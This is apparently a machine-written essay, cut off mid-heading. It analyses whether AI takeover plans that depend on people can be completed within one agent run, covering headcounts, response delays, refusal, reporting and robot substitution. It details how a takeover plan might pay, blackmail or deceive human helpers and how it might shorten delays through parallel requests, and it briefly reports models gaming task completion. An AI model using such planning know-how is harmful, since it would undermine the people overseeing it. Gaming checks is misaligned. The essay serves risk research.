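# AI plans that depend on human cooperation: delay, refusal and reporting within one agent's run

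## Plans that need people, and what one run of an agent is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. AI safety researchers worry that a very capable agent might pursue aims that conflict with people's interests and, in the extreme case, permanently take control from them. Many of the plans they have imagined for such an agent include steps that only people can carry out. The agent has to get someone to help with these steps, and people take time to answer, turn requests down, and sometimes tell others what the agent asked.

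### The mail-order laboratory

The best-known plan of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He described it in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), and MIRI repeated it in 2014 in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a public appeal for more such stories. An AI with only an internet connection designs materials that do not yet exist. It orders the ingredients by email from commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. It then finds at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into receiving the parcels and combining the contents. The result is a crude machine, which the AI uses to build better machines without further human help.

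One reply to MIRI's appeal complained that, without a stated level of technology and the AI's goals, it was a request for horror fiction. That seems fair about the machine at the end of the story. The middle depends much less on exotic technology, since it involves tasks that software cannot do itself, such as signing for a parcel. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation on robot safety, write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". This is still roughly right for most physical tasks outside a factory, and for signatures and votes. It is a little too strong as a general claim, because software already runs a good deal of machinery, and they expect robots to change the situation further.

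A human step is a step in a plan that the agent cannot complete until some person acts. Yudkowsky's story has more of them than it first seems to. Somebody at the laboratory has to process the order, and somebody has to drive the van. These people stay in the background of the story, doing their normal jobs at their usual speed, and only the last person gets an unusual request. The AI cannot remove the laboratory's 72-hour delay by thinking faster. Other scenarios vary enormously in how many people they need.

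Yudkowsky's phrase also roughly covers the ways an agent can get a human step done. It can hire someone, offering money or some other return for the work. It can persuade them by giving them a reason to want to help or to fear not helping, so blackmail counts as persuasion. Or it can deceive them about what they are doing or for whom. These methods overlap. In a, passage from Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* that the post *one does not simply replace the humans* quotes, the AI bribes or persuades a helper "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI roughly as capable as people across the board). That helper may take the money knowingly but be unaware of everything else. Their ignorance helps the plan, because a person who sees nothing odd in a request has little reason to refuse it and nothing to report.

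Many plans with human steps are small, such as talking an office manager into approving a purchase. A takeover-scale plan is one that, if it succeeded, would give an AI system lasting control that people could not reverse. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI" as systems that, together with their factories, mines and robots, need no mental or physical work from people to keep going and growing. If a plague killed everyone, these systems would repair what broke and keep their own power plants running. An AI could in principle hold irreversible control well before it was self-sufficient, while people still did the maintenance. In Yudkowsky's story, the machine in the beaker provides control and self-sufficiency at once. Without such a machine, the AI would need people's work after the takeover as well as before it.

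In several of the replies to MIRI, the AI was in no hurry. One proposed an AI that gets its resources legally, by running a very successful business, and argued that an AI which expects people to destroy it on discovery should prefer a slow and careful route to a quick gamble. Another imagined an AI that spends 50, 100 or even 500 years using thousands of invented personas to fund people who believe they have found a generous investor. A good objection to the business version was that an AI running a company has the powers people accept in a chief executive. It can negotiate a merger, but it cannot simply instruct the staff to do something monstrous, and having more time does not obviously change that.

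The patient versions also assume that the same agent, or at least the same goal, lasts through the wait. This is obvious for a person, but for current AI agents it is an open question, and the answer depends on what happens when the agent stops.

### What counts as one run

A run is one continuous deployment of one AI agent, from its start until someone stops it or it loses its working memory. Researchers often call this a "rollout". A developer trains a model once, which fixes a very large set of numbers called its weights, and can then start any number of runs from the same weights. Each run has its own instructions and history. Two runs of one model can happen at the same time with no information about each other, and a later run may have no record of an earlier one.

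There are three ways of saying how long a run is, and they come apart easily.

The simplest measure of a run's length is calendar time, meaning the hours, days or weeks between its start and its end. People live by calendar time, so it matters most when a plan has to wait for them. "Run length" means calendar time unless otherwise stated.

A run's length can also be measured in working steps, meaning how much the agent reads, writes and does. The usual unit is the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. An agent can take a great many steps in an afternoon, or very few in a month if it spends the month waiting for a reply.

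An agent's unbroken working memory lasts until its context window fills, and how long that takes depends on how busy the agent is. The context window is the text a language model can take into account at one time, including its instructions and the record of what it has done so far. If the window holds a million tokens, an agent that uses 40,000 tokens a day, about what a person might read or think in that time, would fill it in 25 days. An agent that uses 40,000 tokens an hour would fill it in 25 hours.

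News reports most often cite a different figure. The evaluation group METR reports how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. An agent may finish a "one-day task" in twenty minutes, so finishing one does not show that it could keep a project going for a day, let alone for weeks spent mostly waiting for other people. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), suspects that the tasks behind METR's trend happen to need little memory. If so, the trend is weaker evidence about long plans than it appears to be.

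A run need not end when the context window fills up. Many agents now use compaction, in which the agent summarizes its work as the window fills and then continues from the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) points out that this is functionally the same as leaving notes in a memory file, so the end of a run is less clear than the definition suggests. A sensible convention is that the run continues for as long as the summary preserves what the agent was doing and why. If the summary loses that information, the agent's working memory is gone and the run has ended. Models differ in how well they use their notes. In a test described in the same post, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always found a way to mention it. The post predicts steady improvement, with newer models already using their notes better.

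Developers have their own reasons to keep runs separate. An agent that learns continuously behaves differently from week to week, which makes its faults hard to reproduce, and improving it at one task can make it worse at another. Restarting from a known state is very convenient. But a worker who forgets everything overnight is not very useful, and Herd compares today's models to people with dense amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learn the job. He expects the commercial incentives for memory that lasts "beyond a single session" to prevail. Developers can also save earlier states and restore them when something breaks, as programmers do with old versions of their code, which weakens the case for making agents forget.

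### Whether the goal outlasts the run

The length of a run would matter much less if every run of a model had the same goals. A later run could then continue a plan that an earlier run had started, provided the earlier run left some record (a hand-over). If goals vary from one context to another, a later run may not pursue the plan, and a harmful plan may then have to begin and end within a single run.

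Even within one run, a plan serves an agent's goal only if that goal extends far enough ahead for the plan to succeed and for the agent to use the result. An agent whose only goal is to book a meeting room by noon gains nothing from a scheme that produces results next month.

A goal may belong to a particular run rather than to the model. Training leaves a model with many habits that different situations trigger, and becoming more capable does not obviously make those habits more coherent. People, similarly, can gain money and useful friends without working out what they really want. A long task does require consistency, because all the actions taken to complete it must serve the same end. But this requirement applies to the process doing the task, so each run might meet it separately, even if the model has no settled purpose across runs. Models do seem, on the whole, to try to finish what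 the current prompt asks of them. They do not look for further tasks or lobby users to supply some, as one might expect if they valued completing tasks for its own sake.

The case for treating the model, rather than a single run, as the unit is that a model shows a recognisable character across runs. Among the early reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 both clearly tended, across conversations, to try to get tasks to count as complete. Experimenters who worked with o3 and the slightly older Sonnet 3.5 ruled out innocent explanations one by one, and concluded that confusion and plain obedience to the prompt did not fully explain what the models did. Some preference that extended beyond the single episode had to be part of the explanation. Training provides a further argument, because it would be surprising if a model that learns on tasks lasting weeks did not pick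 up longer-range tendencies.

It is reasonable to be unsure here, and the two positions are closer than they look. Both allow that an agent might drift towards new aims or into incoherence if a single run lasted far longer than any in its training. This is a problem for a plan that depends on slow people, because extending the run to wait for them also gives the agent's goal more time to change. Lasting memory carries a similar risk. In Herd's example, an agent comes to believe that "people" includes AIs and stores that belief. Its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people would then apply quite differently, though nobody had changed the commitment itself.

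Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott took the disagreement further in *Context-dependent consequentialism* (2024), an unfinished written dialogue. MacDermott distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from a system that can work towards goals but whose goal, if any, depends on the context. He thinks high capability implies only the second kind, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen thinks context-dependent goals are unstable in a highly capable system and will not last once the system reflects on them.

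Their test case is an AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning and runs short of computing power. Gillen expects it would try to get processors that nobody had assigned to it, perhaps by asking people for access. He argues that research consists largely of noticing what you lack and finding a way to get it. An AI that can do original research must have learned to do this across thousands of different situations, and seeking processors is one more instance. He claims that any truly novel project of that length would contain more than ten parts further removed from the training data than this. MacDermott acknowledged having no refutation ready.

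MacDermott pictures a system that improves mainly by building up a larger stock of good habits and combining them well. It might plan its chess moves by looking ahead and still choose its jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It could know how to obtain the processors without using that knowledge in its planning. His deliberately silly example is a capable model trained to output only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". He doubts that the model would search for strategies to achieve "blah", and thinks it would more likely bypass its planning machinery. Gillen came to accept this for the single word, but not for longer stretches of behaviour. He describes an AI whose training has given it a slanted research style and which works on a hard problem for six months. He says it will notice that certain kinds of idea never occur to it, and will work to correct the slant because it hinders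 the research.

MacDermott tried one side example, about how a model completes a familiar string of characters, on an older OpenAI model for fun, but on the main question both MacDermott and Gillen relied on intuitions about what training tends to produce. Gillen's argument gets stronger as tasks get longer and less predictable. A takeover-scale plan with human steps is about as unpredictable as a task can be, since any of the people involved may do something the agent did not foresee. An agent able to carry out such a plan would be close to the kind he describes. MacDermott's account looks better for agents that are very good at long tasks of a familiar sort, which is what developers mostly try to build. It would be rash to count on a model's next run either sharing or not sharing the aims of its last one.

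If MacDermott is right about even some agents, any plan of theirs that depends on human cooperation has to fit the time people take and the risk they bring into one continuous run. Do delay, refusal and reporting make such plans too long or too risky to complete in one run?

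## How many people a plan needs

The answer depends a good deal on how many people must act for the plan to succeed and how many the agent must approach. Either number can be larger.

Because some people refuse, an organiser has to ask more people than the plan needs. Suppose a village fair needs six stewards, and one in four of the people asked says yes. The organiser will have to ask 24 people on average. Filling *k* places at an acceptance rate of *a* takes *k*/*a* approaches on average, as long as people decide independently and there are enough of them to ask. The 18 or so who decline still know that the organiser was looking for stewards. This is harmless for a fair, but if a plan would fail should the wrong person hear of it, the people who decline matter as much as the people who help.

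By contrast, an agent that buys from companies can get work from dozens of people by making one approach, as happens in the mail-order laboratory story. Similarly, a couple ordering a wedding cake talk to one baker, but the order also gives work to the baker's assistant, a flour mill and a delivery driver, whom the couple never meet.

### Particular people, replaceable roles and chains

The number of people a plan needs is a poor guide to its difficulty unless one also knows how their roles fit together. For example, selling an inherited house involves perhaps a dozen people in three different arrangements.

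If three siblings own the house together, all three must sign to sell it. Nobody can replace the brother who lives abroad, so if he refuses, there is no sale. The number of people approached is the same as the number who must act, and a fourth owner could only make the sale less likely.

The removal firm is replaceable. If the first firm is fully booked, the family makes another phone call and loses perhaps a day. But if there is only one firm, as there may be on a small island, the family needs its agreement as much as the brother's.

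The buyer's mortgage is a chain, in which each person has to wait for the previous one to finish, so their delays add up. A surveyor inspects the house, the lender decides based on the surveyor's report, and the lawyers complete the sale once the lender has released the money. All of these people are easy to replace at the start, but replacing one halfway through means repeating work, since a new surveyor, for example, would have to inspect the house again.

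Many human steps need several of the available people but not all of them. A plan that needs a majority vote from a committee of nine needs five members, so it can survive four refusals but not five. In general, a step needs *k* people out of the *N* who could do it. A single refusal blocks the step if *k* equals *N*, but refusals only cause delay if *N* is far larger than *k*. *N* tends to be large for ordinary work and small for anything that requires authority, ownership or a rare skill. This makes a takeover-scale plan harder, since lasting control usually depends on people who already have some authority.

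### Headcounts in published scenarios

Takeover scenarios seldom specify how many people the plan needs, but rough estimates are possible. The lowest is for the mail-order story, in which one person gets an unusual request.

The plan in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, needs many more people. The AIs' advantage is their great number, since they are not much cleverer than people. They make money, do research and recruit human allies through promises, threats and deception. Some of these allies, such as those who provide property or computers, could be replaced. The AIs also put pressure on particular people, including political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs. Karnofsky gives no total, but it seems safe to say that the plan involves at least hundreds of people, a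 few of whom would be very hard to replace.

A 2023 thought experiment, run as a series of Twitter polls, imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people but is not allowed to improve itself or invent new technology. It has to earn money, pay or persuade people to do things, prevent rival AIs from appearing, and keep gathering power until the people working for it take control. It automates the infrastructure only after that. The plan therefore needs people until nearly the end, and enough of them to take over a country. Hardly any respondents doubted that the AI could hire people. They most doubted that it could stop rivals, which 43.7% thought would probably work and 48.6% thought would not. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% expected the AI to succeed and 49.1% did not. The respondents were followers of one account answering loosely worded questions, so the figures show where their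 doubts lay but are not much use as probabilities.

One objection to such a plan is that no single mind could manage so many people. The thought experiment's author replied that the AI could run hundreds or thousands of copies of itself as managers. This would handle the workload, but each copy is a separate run. Both this scenario and Karnofsky's rely on many runs that share an aim and keep each other informed. A single run waiting for replies cannot assume that other runs will do this.

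The largest counts come from history. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that even dictators need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. Seizing power takes fewer people than holding it. Some coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions", which would be a few thousand soldiers at most, when those soldiers could keep other forces from intervening.

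That proviso depends on many more people. The rest of the army has to stand aside, and so, in practice, do the police and most officials. None of them has to help the plotters, but any sizeable group of them could ruin the plan by acting against it. The plotters still need cooperation after the coup, because soldiers and tax collectors have to keep coming to work. A ruler's staff can refuse at any time, whereas a helper who mixes two ingredients is needed only once.

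### Forethought's argument that AI removes the need

Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end leaders' dependence on human cooperation. Power has always been spread across society because exercising it took many people's work, and people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been one of the main checks on leaders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, a leader no longer has to win those people over. The systems could be loyal to one person from the start. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because the regime would not need the strikers. A leader who took power in a coup could eventually replace even the allies who had helped.

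The report also estimates that if AI systems by 2030 need about as much computation as a human brain, a leading developer could run one to ten billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. For physical work, the report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, though mass production might bring that below $1. Since a few battalions have been enough in the past, the danger could become serious before an army is fully automated.

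Forethought's report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Its argument also applies to an AI acting for itself, since anything that lets a general do without soldiers would let an AI do without them too. The report briefly covers a mixed case, in which someone stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and those systems later take power themselves.

The report's argument depends on demanding conditions. All the risks it describes require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, when the report appeared, and most of its military routes also require that armed forces have already put autonomous systems into wide use. People make many decisions in the report's own illustrations. Officials buy robots during a crisis with a rival power, a president orders AI into the executive branch while some officials resign in protest, and judges allow the deployment to go ahead.

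So the human steps now come earlier and are more ordinary. An official who would never join a coup may be willing to approve a purchase, especially if a rival country is buying the same thing. This seems to me the most worrying part of the argument, because the people whose refusal could matter most would be deciding whether to approve a purchase.

Equipping an army with automated systems takes years, so an agent that had to bring about the automation within a single run would need a very long run. But if governments and companies automate for their own reasons, many steps would no longer need people by the time a later agent started its run.

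### The people the scenarios leave out

Sceptics think that the scenarios with low headcounts leave out people the plan would need. They argue that a new weapon or an unknown kind of machine requires much more than a good design. People have to make precise parts, obtain unusual materials, run tests, and learn from the failures how to build it. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out, even though established industries with government backing did the work. Sceptics conclude that a handful of strangers hired online would not build something harder in a few months, however clever their instructions were.

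The sceptics also doubt that an AI could hold a large following together. Napoleon's soldiers followed a man they could see, whose victories they had shared. An AI that communicates by text or video might need a human front man to inspire that kind of loyalty. The plan would then depend completely on one particular person, even if its thousands of followers were replaceable. Money is an imperfect substitute for loyalty, because governments can freeze it.

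The argument about industry is the better of the two. It shows that the single helper in the mail-order story relies on a long chain of earlier work, which the story assumes will succeed at the first attempt. How much this matters depends on what the people left out of the story would have to do. Machinists and lab technicians filling routine orders would add delay but little risk of refusal, since nobody has to persuade them. If the work is new enough to need a dedicated team for years, its members will begin to wonder what they are building. One answer to the sceptics is that AI researchers thinking much faster than people would need fewer rounds of trial and error. That may well be true of design, but faster thinking helps less with building and testing, where materials and equipment limit the speed.

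The argument about loyalty seems weaker, because companies get a lot of work from people who have never met the chief executive and feel no loyalty to the firm. A plan made up of ordinary paid tasks could work without a leader who inspires loyalty, though probably not if it needs people to take serious personal risks, as soldiers in a coup do.

### Would a good planner choose a plan with fewer people?

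Counting the people in other writers' stories may seem irrelevant, because a capable planner would compare many plans and choose one that needed very few people, or wait until machines could do the work.

The relevant number is the fewest people that any workable plan available to the agent needs. Considering more plans can lower that number but not raise it, so if the published scenarios would work, their headcounts are upper limits. People who have thought about the problem only briefly are unlikely to have found the plan that needs the fewest people.

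But the published scenarios also suggest that a plan involving fewer people relies more on untested technology, which may fail. The mail-order story needs only one knowing helper, but it assumes a machine that nobody knows how to build. The Twitter thought experiment rules out new inventions, and its plan needs people at almost every stage. Karnofsky's AIs are in between, with some new weapons and many allies.

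A plan that involves more people can be more likely to succeed. Someone organising a surprise party could rely on the one neighbour who has a spare key, or could ask any of twenty friends to keep the guest out of the house for an hour. The first plan fails if the neighbour is away. The second may take several phone calls and will nearly always work, although each call is another chance for the secret to get out. A sensible planner would compare the overall chances of success, and might well choose to make ten ordinary requests rather than a single unusual one.

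The objection also depends on the agent having many workable plans. An AI that could easily take over by dozens of routes would avoid those that relied on people who might not cooperate. If it had only two or three workable routes, it would have to accept whatever human steps they contained, and developers and governments could concentrate on making those steps harder. The AI's range of options depends on how far its abilities exceed ours, so people who use the objection to show that human cooperation is no obstacle have usually assumed a very large gap from the start.

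Waiting for machines that can replace human helpers is likely to take longer than any run under way today, so the agent would have to rely on a later run having the same goal. In the meantime, a newer model may replace the agent, or people may improve their safeguards. How much the delay would hurt the plan depends on how soon robots can do manual work.

### How far robots can replace hands

Robots in late 2026 can do some jobs very well but still fail at others that a child could manage. In November Google DeepMind announced a robot-control model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) noted that this was a proof of concept and that the company did not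 disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the work took or how fast the line was moving. A failure rate of one in 25 is impressive for a humanoid, but it would be a nuisance in a factory that fits thousands of parts a day.

The same model's results vary widely away from the production line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model had a success rate of 93% at closing a toolbox lid and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0% on both tasks for the previous model.

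General-purpose language models can now operate robots too, which matters more for the kind of agent discussed here because the same system could both make the plan and do the physical work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. It then faced ten new scenes per task, starting afresh each time with only the notes and code it had written, so the test was also a small example of a successful hand-over. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra made no mistakes on the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack.

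Real objects are harder to handle than simulated ones. The robotics company XDOF had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots on sixteen tasks, with thirty attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported that the model succeeded 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in the same test.

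Robots are improving so quickly that any headcount based on today's will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot-control systems, found that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about half an hour and costs $115 in model fees, several times the cost of hiring a person for that time in most places. If the pace since September continues for a year, the completion rate would rise to nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 per task. If progress returns to its two-year trend, the rate would be about a quarter. I would not put much weight on the higher figure, because it projects a year of progress from three months, but even the lower one is a large change.

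A benchmark also provides a working robot in the right place, which a real plan would have to arrange. Today somebody has to sell the machine, deliver it, install it and repair it when it breaks. For a single errand, using a robot may therefore add more human steps than it removes. Once robots are common in warehouses, hospitals and homes, an agent might need only permission to use them.

Robots will probably take over replaceable manual roles first, which are also the easiest to fill with people. In the house sale, a good enough robot could carry out the furniture and a camera drone might do much of the surveyor's inspection, but the three siblings would still have to sign.

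## How long people take to respond

The response time of a human step is the calendar time between the agent's request and the person's answer or finished action. It includes the time the person takes to notice the request, decide what to do, do the work and deliver the result. For example, a brother who lives abroad may be willing to sell the house, but the sale still has to wait until he signs.

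Suppose an agent organising the village fair emails a carpenter on Monday evening to ask for a painted wooden stall. The carpenter reads the email on Tuesday morning, checks the diary and agrees on Wednesday, builds and paints the stall on Saturday, and drops it off the next Monday. The agent waits a week for a stall that takes about six hours of work.

Money and urgency can shorten some of these delays. A phone call would get the carpenter's attention within minutes. A higher fee might persuade the carpenter to agree on the spot and to work on Thursday evening instead of Saturday. Neither would make the paint dry faster, and if the stall needs the parish council's permission, it has to wait for the council's next meeting. A courier can speed up a local delivery, but a parcel from another continent will still take a day or more.

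People typically take orders of magnitude longer to pick up a small online task than to do it. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017) found this in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, which covers 27 million tasks that over 70,000 people did between 2012 and 2016. The median pickup time was about 23 minutes for tasks with a clearly marked example and about 105 minutes for tasks without one. Clear instructions may therefore save more time than quick workers do. But this is a correlation, and the researchers had no data on pay, so the requesters who wrote good examples may also have paid better.

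### Waits in sequence and waits side by side

In a chain like the buyer's mortgage, ten people who take a day each on average need ten days.

If all ten requests can go out at once, the step lasts only as long as the slowest reply. The usual simple model is the exponential distribution, in which a person who has not yet answered has the same chance of answering in the next hour, however long the wait has been. With ten such people, each averaging one day, the first reply arrives after an average of a tenth of a day. The next of the remaining nine takes another ninth of a day on average, and so on until the last person, who takes another full day on average. The average total is 1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.9 days.

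Asking more people in parallel adds little time. The slowest of a hundred such replies takes about 5.2 days on average, and the slowest of a thousand about 7.5. So a plan that needs replies from a hundred people at once can be quicker than one that needs replies from six people one after another.

An agent can save more time by asking more people than it needs. If it asks twenty people and needs only the first ten replies, the average wait drops from 2.9 days to about 16 hours, because the slower half no longer matters. This works only for replaceable roles, and ten more people know about the request. The 16-hour estimate is only valid if everyone agrees and their delays are independent. Each time someone refuses, the agent has to start again with somebody else, and if all twenty people work in the same office, they may all be away for the same public holiday.

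### Typical replies are quick, but some are very slow

The exponential model underestimates how often people take a very long time to reply. The largest study of reply times, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), drew on a dataset of 16 billion emails from two million Yahoo Mail users. It measured reply times between pairs of users who had each sent the other at least five replies. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, and the most common reply time was two minutes. But the average was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours, because a small number of replies took weeks or longer.

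For a chain of ten emails, multiplying the median reply time by ten gives an estimate of about eight hours, while multiplying the average gives eight days. Most chains would finish somewhere in between. If one reply in ten takes more than a day, a chain of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one reply that slow.

An agent writing to strangers should expect longer waits than Kooti and colleagues found, because the pairs they studied already knew each other and the reply times leave out every email that got no answer. Users replied to about 25% of the emails they received on quiet days, but less than 5% on days when they received around a hundred. Much of that mail was advertising and spam, but the share answered also fell when the researchers counted only emails from people the user had written to before. When busy users did reply, they replied faster than usual, so a heavy workload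 seems to make people ignore emails more than answer them slowly.

Some of the variation is predictable. The median reply from a phone took 28 minutes, compared with 62 minutes from a desktop computer, probably because people carry their phones and get notifications. People took longer to answer emails that arrived at night or on a weekend, and emails with attachments. The best single predictor was how quickly the person had usually replied before. An agent with access to someone's old correspondence could estimate their reply time well, but it would have to guess for a stranger.

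Iribarren and Moro (2007), in *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks*, studied a campaign in which subscribers to an online newsletter in eleven European markets could earn a reward by recommending it to friends, who could then recommend it to others. Fewer than 9% of the people who received a recommendation passed it on. Those who did took 1.5 days on average, and the slowest took 69 days. The waiting times fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

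The fitted curve implies that half of these people acted within about 4.3 hours. If a plan needed ten of them to act, there would be an even chance of waiting more than 4.3 days for the slowest. Under an exponential distribution with the same median, that figure would be about 17 hours. Sending requests in parallel still helps a great deal, but the long tail of slow responses reduces the benefit.

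### Where the long tail comes from

Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, attributes very long waits to how people work through a to-do list. People mostly do the most important task first, so an important request gets an answer almost at once, while an unimportant one waits until everything above it is done, and new tasks keep arriving above it. Very long waits would be rare if people took tasks in order of arrival or picked them at random. In Barabási's simulations, putting the most important task first produced a long tail of waiting times even when the list had only two tasks.

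On this account, money and urgency speed up a response by moving the request up the recipient's list. This would also explain why the same person can answer one email in two minutes and leave another for a month. A request from a stranger probably starts near the bottom of the list.

Researchers dispute the exact shape of the tail. Barabási's model produces a power law, which has an even heavier tail than the log-normal. *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* reports that a log-normal fits the email data better. It also argues that the model is unrealistic, because in the version that best matches human behaviour, people complete 99.9% of tasks immediately. This objection weakens the model more than the general idea behind it. The choice of curve matters most for extreme delays, since a power law of the kind Barabási proposed has no finite average unless something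 cuts it off.

With either curve, someone who has not answered after a week will probably take a good while longer, whereas in the exponential model the expected remaining wait never changes. If another person could fill the role, it makes sense to set a deadline and ask somebody else once it passes. Nobody can replace the brother abroad, so all anyone can do is remind him.

### Paying people to be ready

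Researchers who use paid online workers have long tried to cut these delays. *CLAMShell* (Haas, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined about 60,000 tasks in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled the abstracts of medical papers. Workers took a median of 36 minutes to accept a task and four minutes to complete it. But a tenth of the tasks took more than 1.1 hours of working time, and the slowest took up to a thousand times as long as the median. Because a batch is complete only when its last task is, a few slow workers delayed everyone else's results.

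To reduce these delays, they gave each slow task to another worker as well, used whichever answer came first, and paid both people. Together with other measures, such as keeping a pool of fast workers on call, this made labelling up to eight times faster. Asking twenty people when only ten answers are needed shortens the wait in the same way.

Keeping people on call shortens response times the most. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, Karger and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that pays workers about 30 cents an hour to keep a browser window open while they do other things. When a task arrives, an alert sounds, and they start within two or three seconds. By calling workers back just before a task was due, the researchers cut the median delay to half a second. If tasks arrive half as fast as the system can recruit a replacement worker, three people on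 standby are enough to keep the chance of finding nobody free below 5%.

Bernstein and colleagues also note that higher pay for the task itself gets more work done, but not nearly this fast. Paying people to be available works better because it removes the time they take to notice a request, and they have already decided to accept the work. Still, between 10% and 20% of the workers on standby never answered the alert. The method suits tasks that take seconds and that almost anyone can do, so it would do little for a plan that needed a judge or a landowner. Somebody also has to recruit the pool beforehand.

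Without such arrangements, the same marketplace is much less predictable. For *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, Ipeirotis recorded the available tasks every hour from January 2009 to April 2010. Under a standard queueing model, a task worth one dollar would take 12.5 minutes on average, but actual completion times roughly followed a power law. Many tasks disappeared after exactly twelve hours or seven days, probably because their listings had expired.

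### The DARPA Network Challenge

A 2009 contest provides the best evidence that strangers can act quickly in large numbers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) explains how the team did it.

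The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who recruited the finder $1,000, and that person's recruiter $500, with the reward halving at each further step. Total payments for one balloon could never exceed $4,000, however long the chain became. Because the finder's share did not depend on the length of the chain, nobody gained by going around the friend who had invited them. People also had a reason to tell friends who were unlikely to see a balloon themselves but might know someone who would.

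Almost 4,400 people joined in the 36 hours or so before the balloons went up. The longest chain of invitations had 14 levels. About 56% of the people in these chains recruited nobody, compared with 91% in Iribarren and Moro's newsletter campaign. The gaps between one person's sign-up and the next were roughly exponential, without the usual long tail. Pickard and colleagues were unsure whether the rewards caused this. Another plausible reason is the deadline a day or two away, which left no time for very late replies and gave everyone a reason to act quickly.

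The nine hours exclude the team's preparation time. Including the 36 hours of recruitment, the effort took about 45 hours, and DARPA had announced the contest more than five weeks earlier. Nine hours was also the best result among 50 to 100 serious teams. The task was unusually easy to delegate, because anyone who saw a large red balloon could report it without training or much thought. Pickard and colleagues' result therefore shows roughly how fast a willing public can respond to a harmless and well-publicised request. A plan that needed secrecy could not use the same method, which depended on people telling their friends.

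### How quickly people respond to AI agents

The best recent data on people responding to AI agents come from software development. To change a shared project, a coding agent opens a pull request, a proposal that somebody has to accept (or "merge") before it takes effect. Projects keep a public record of when each request is merged.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the requests that were accepted, 57.7% were accepted within six minutes. Many of these probably involved little or no human judgement, because the developer who launched the agent, or an automatic rule, may have accepted the work immediately. Accepted requests that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. That figure is a better guide to how long a person needs to look at a request,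 although some of the comments came from bots.

The project an agent sends a request to can affect the wait as much as how well the request is written. Russo found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in waiting time, even after allowing for the agent, the type of change and other features. For waits of several hours, the typical wait at a project one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) slower than average was about 2.8 times as long as at an average project for agents, and 2.2 times as long for people.

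Results also differed between agents. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's pull requests took a median of 13 hours to reach a decision and 43% of them succeeded. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge was shorter for agents than for people in every month from about May 2025. Agents' changes were also less likely to get a review at all, so the shorter merge times don't show that people answer agents faster than they answer each other.

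All of this concerns developers who expect such requests and often launched the agent themselves. A stranger who gets an unexpected email from an AI has much less reason to answer it, so two hours is probably optimistic for most human steps in a larger plan.

### Why faster AI does not remove the wait

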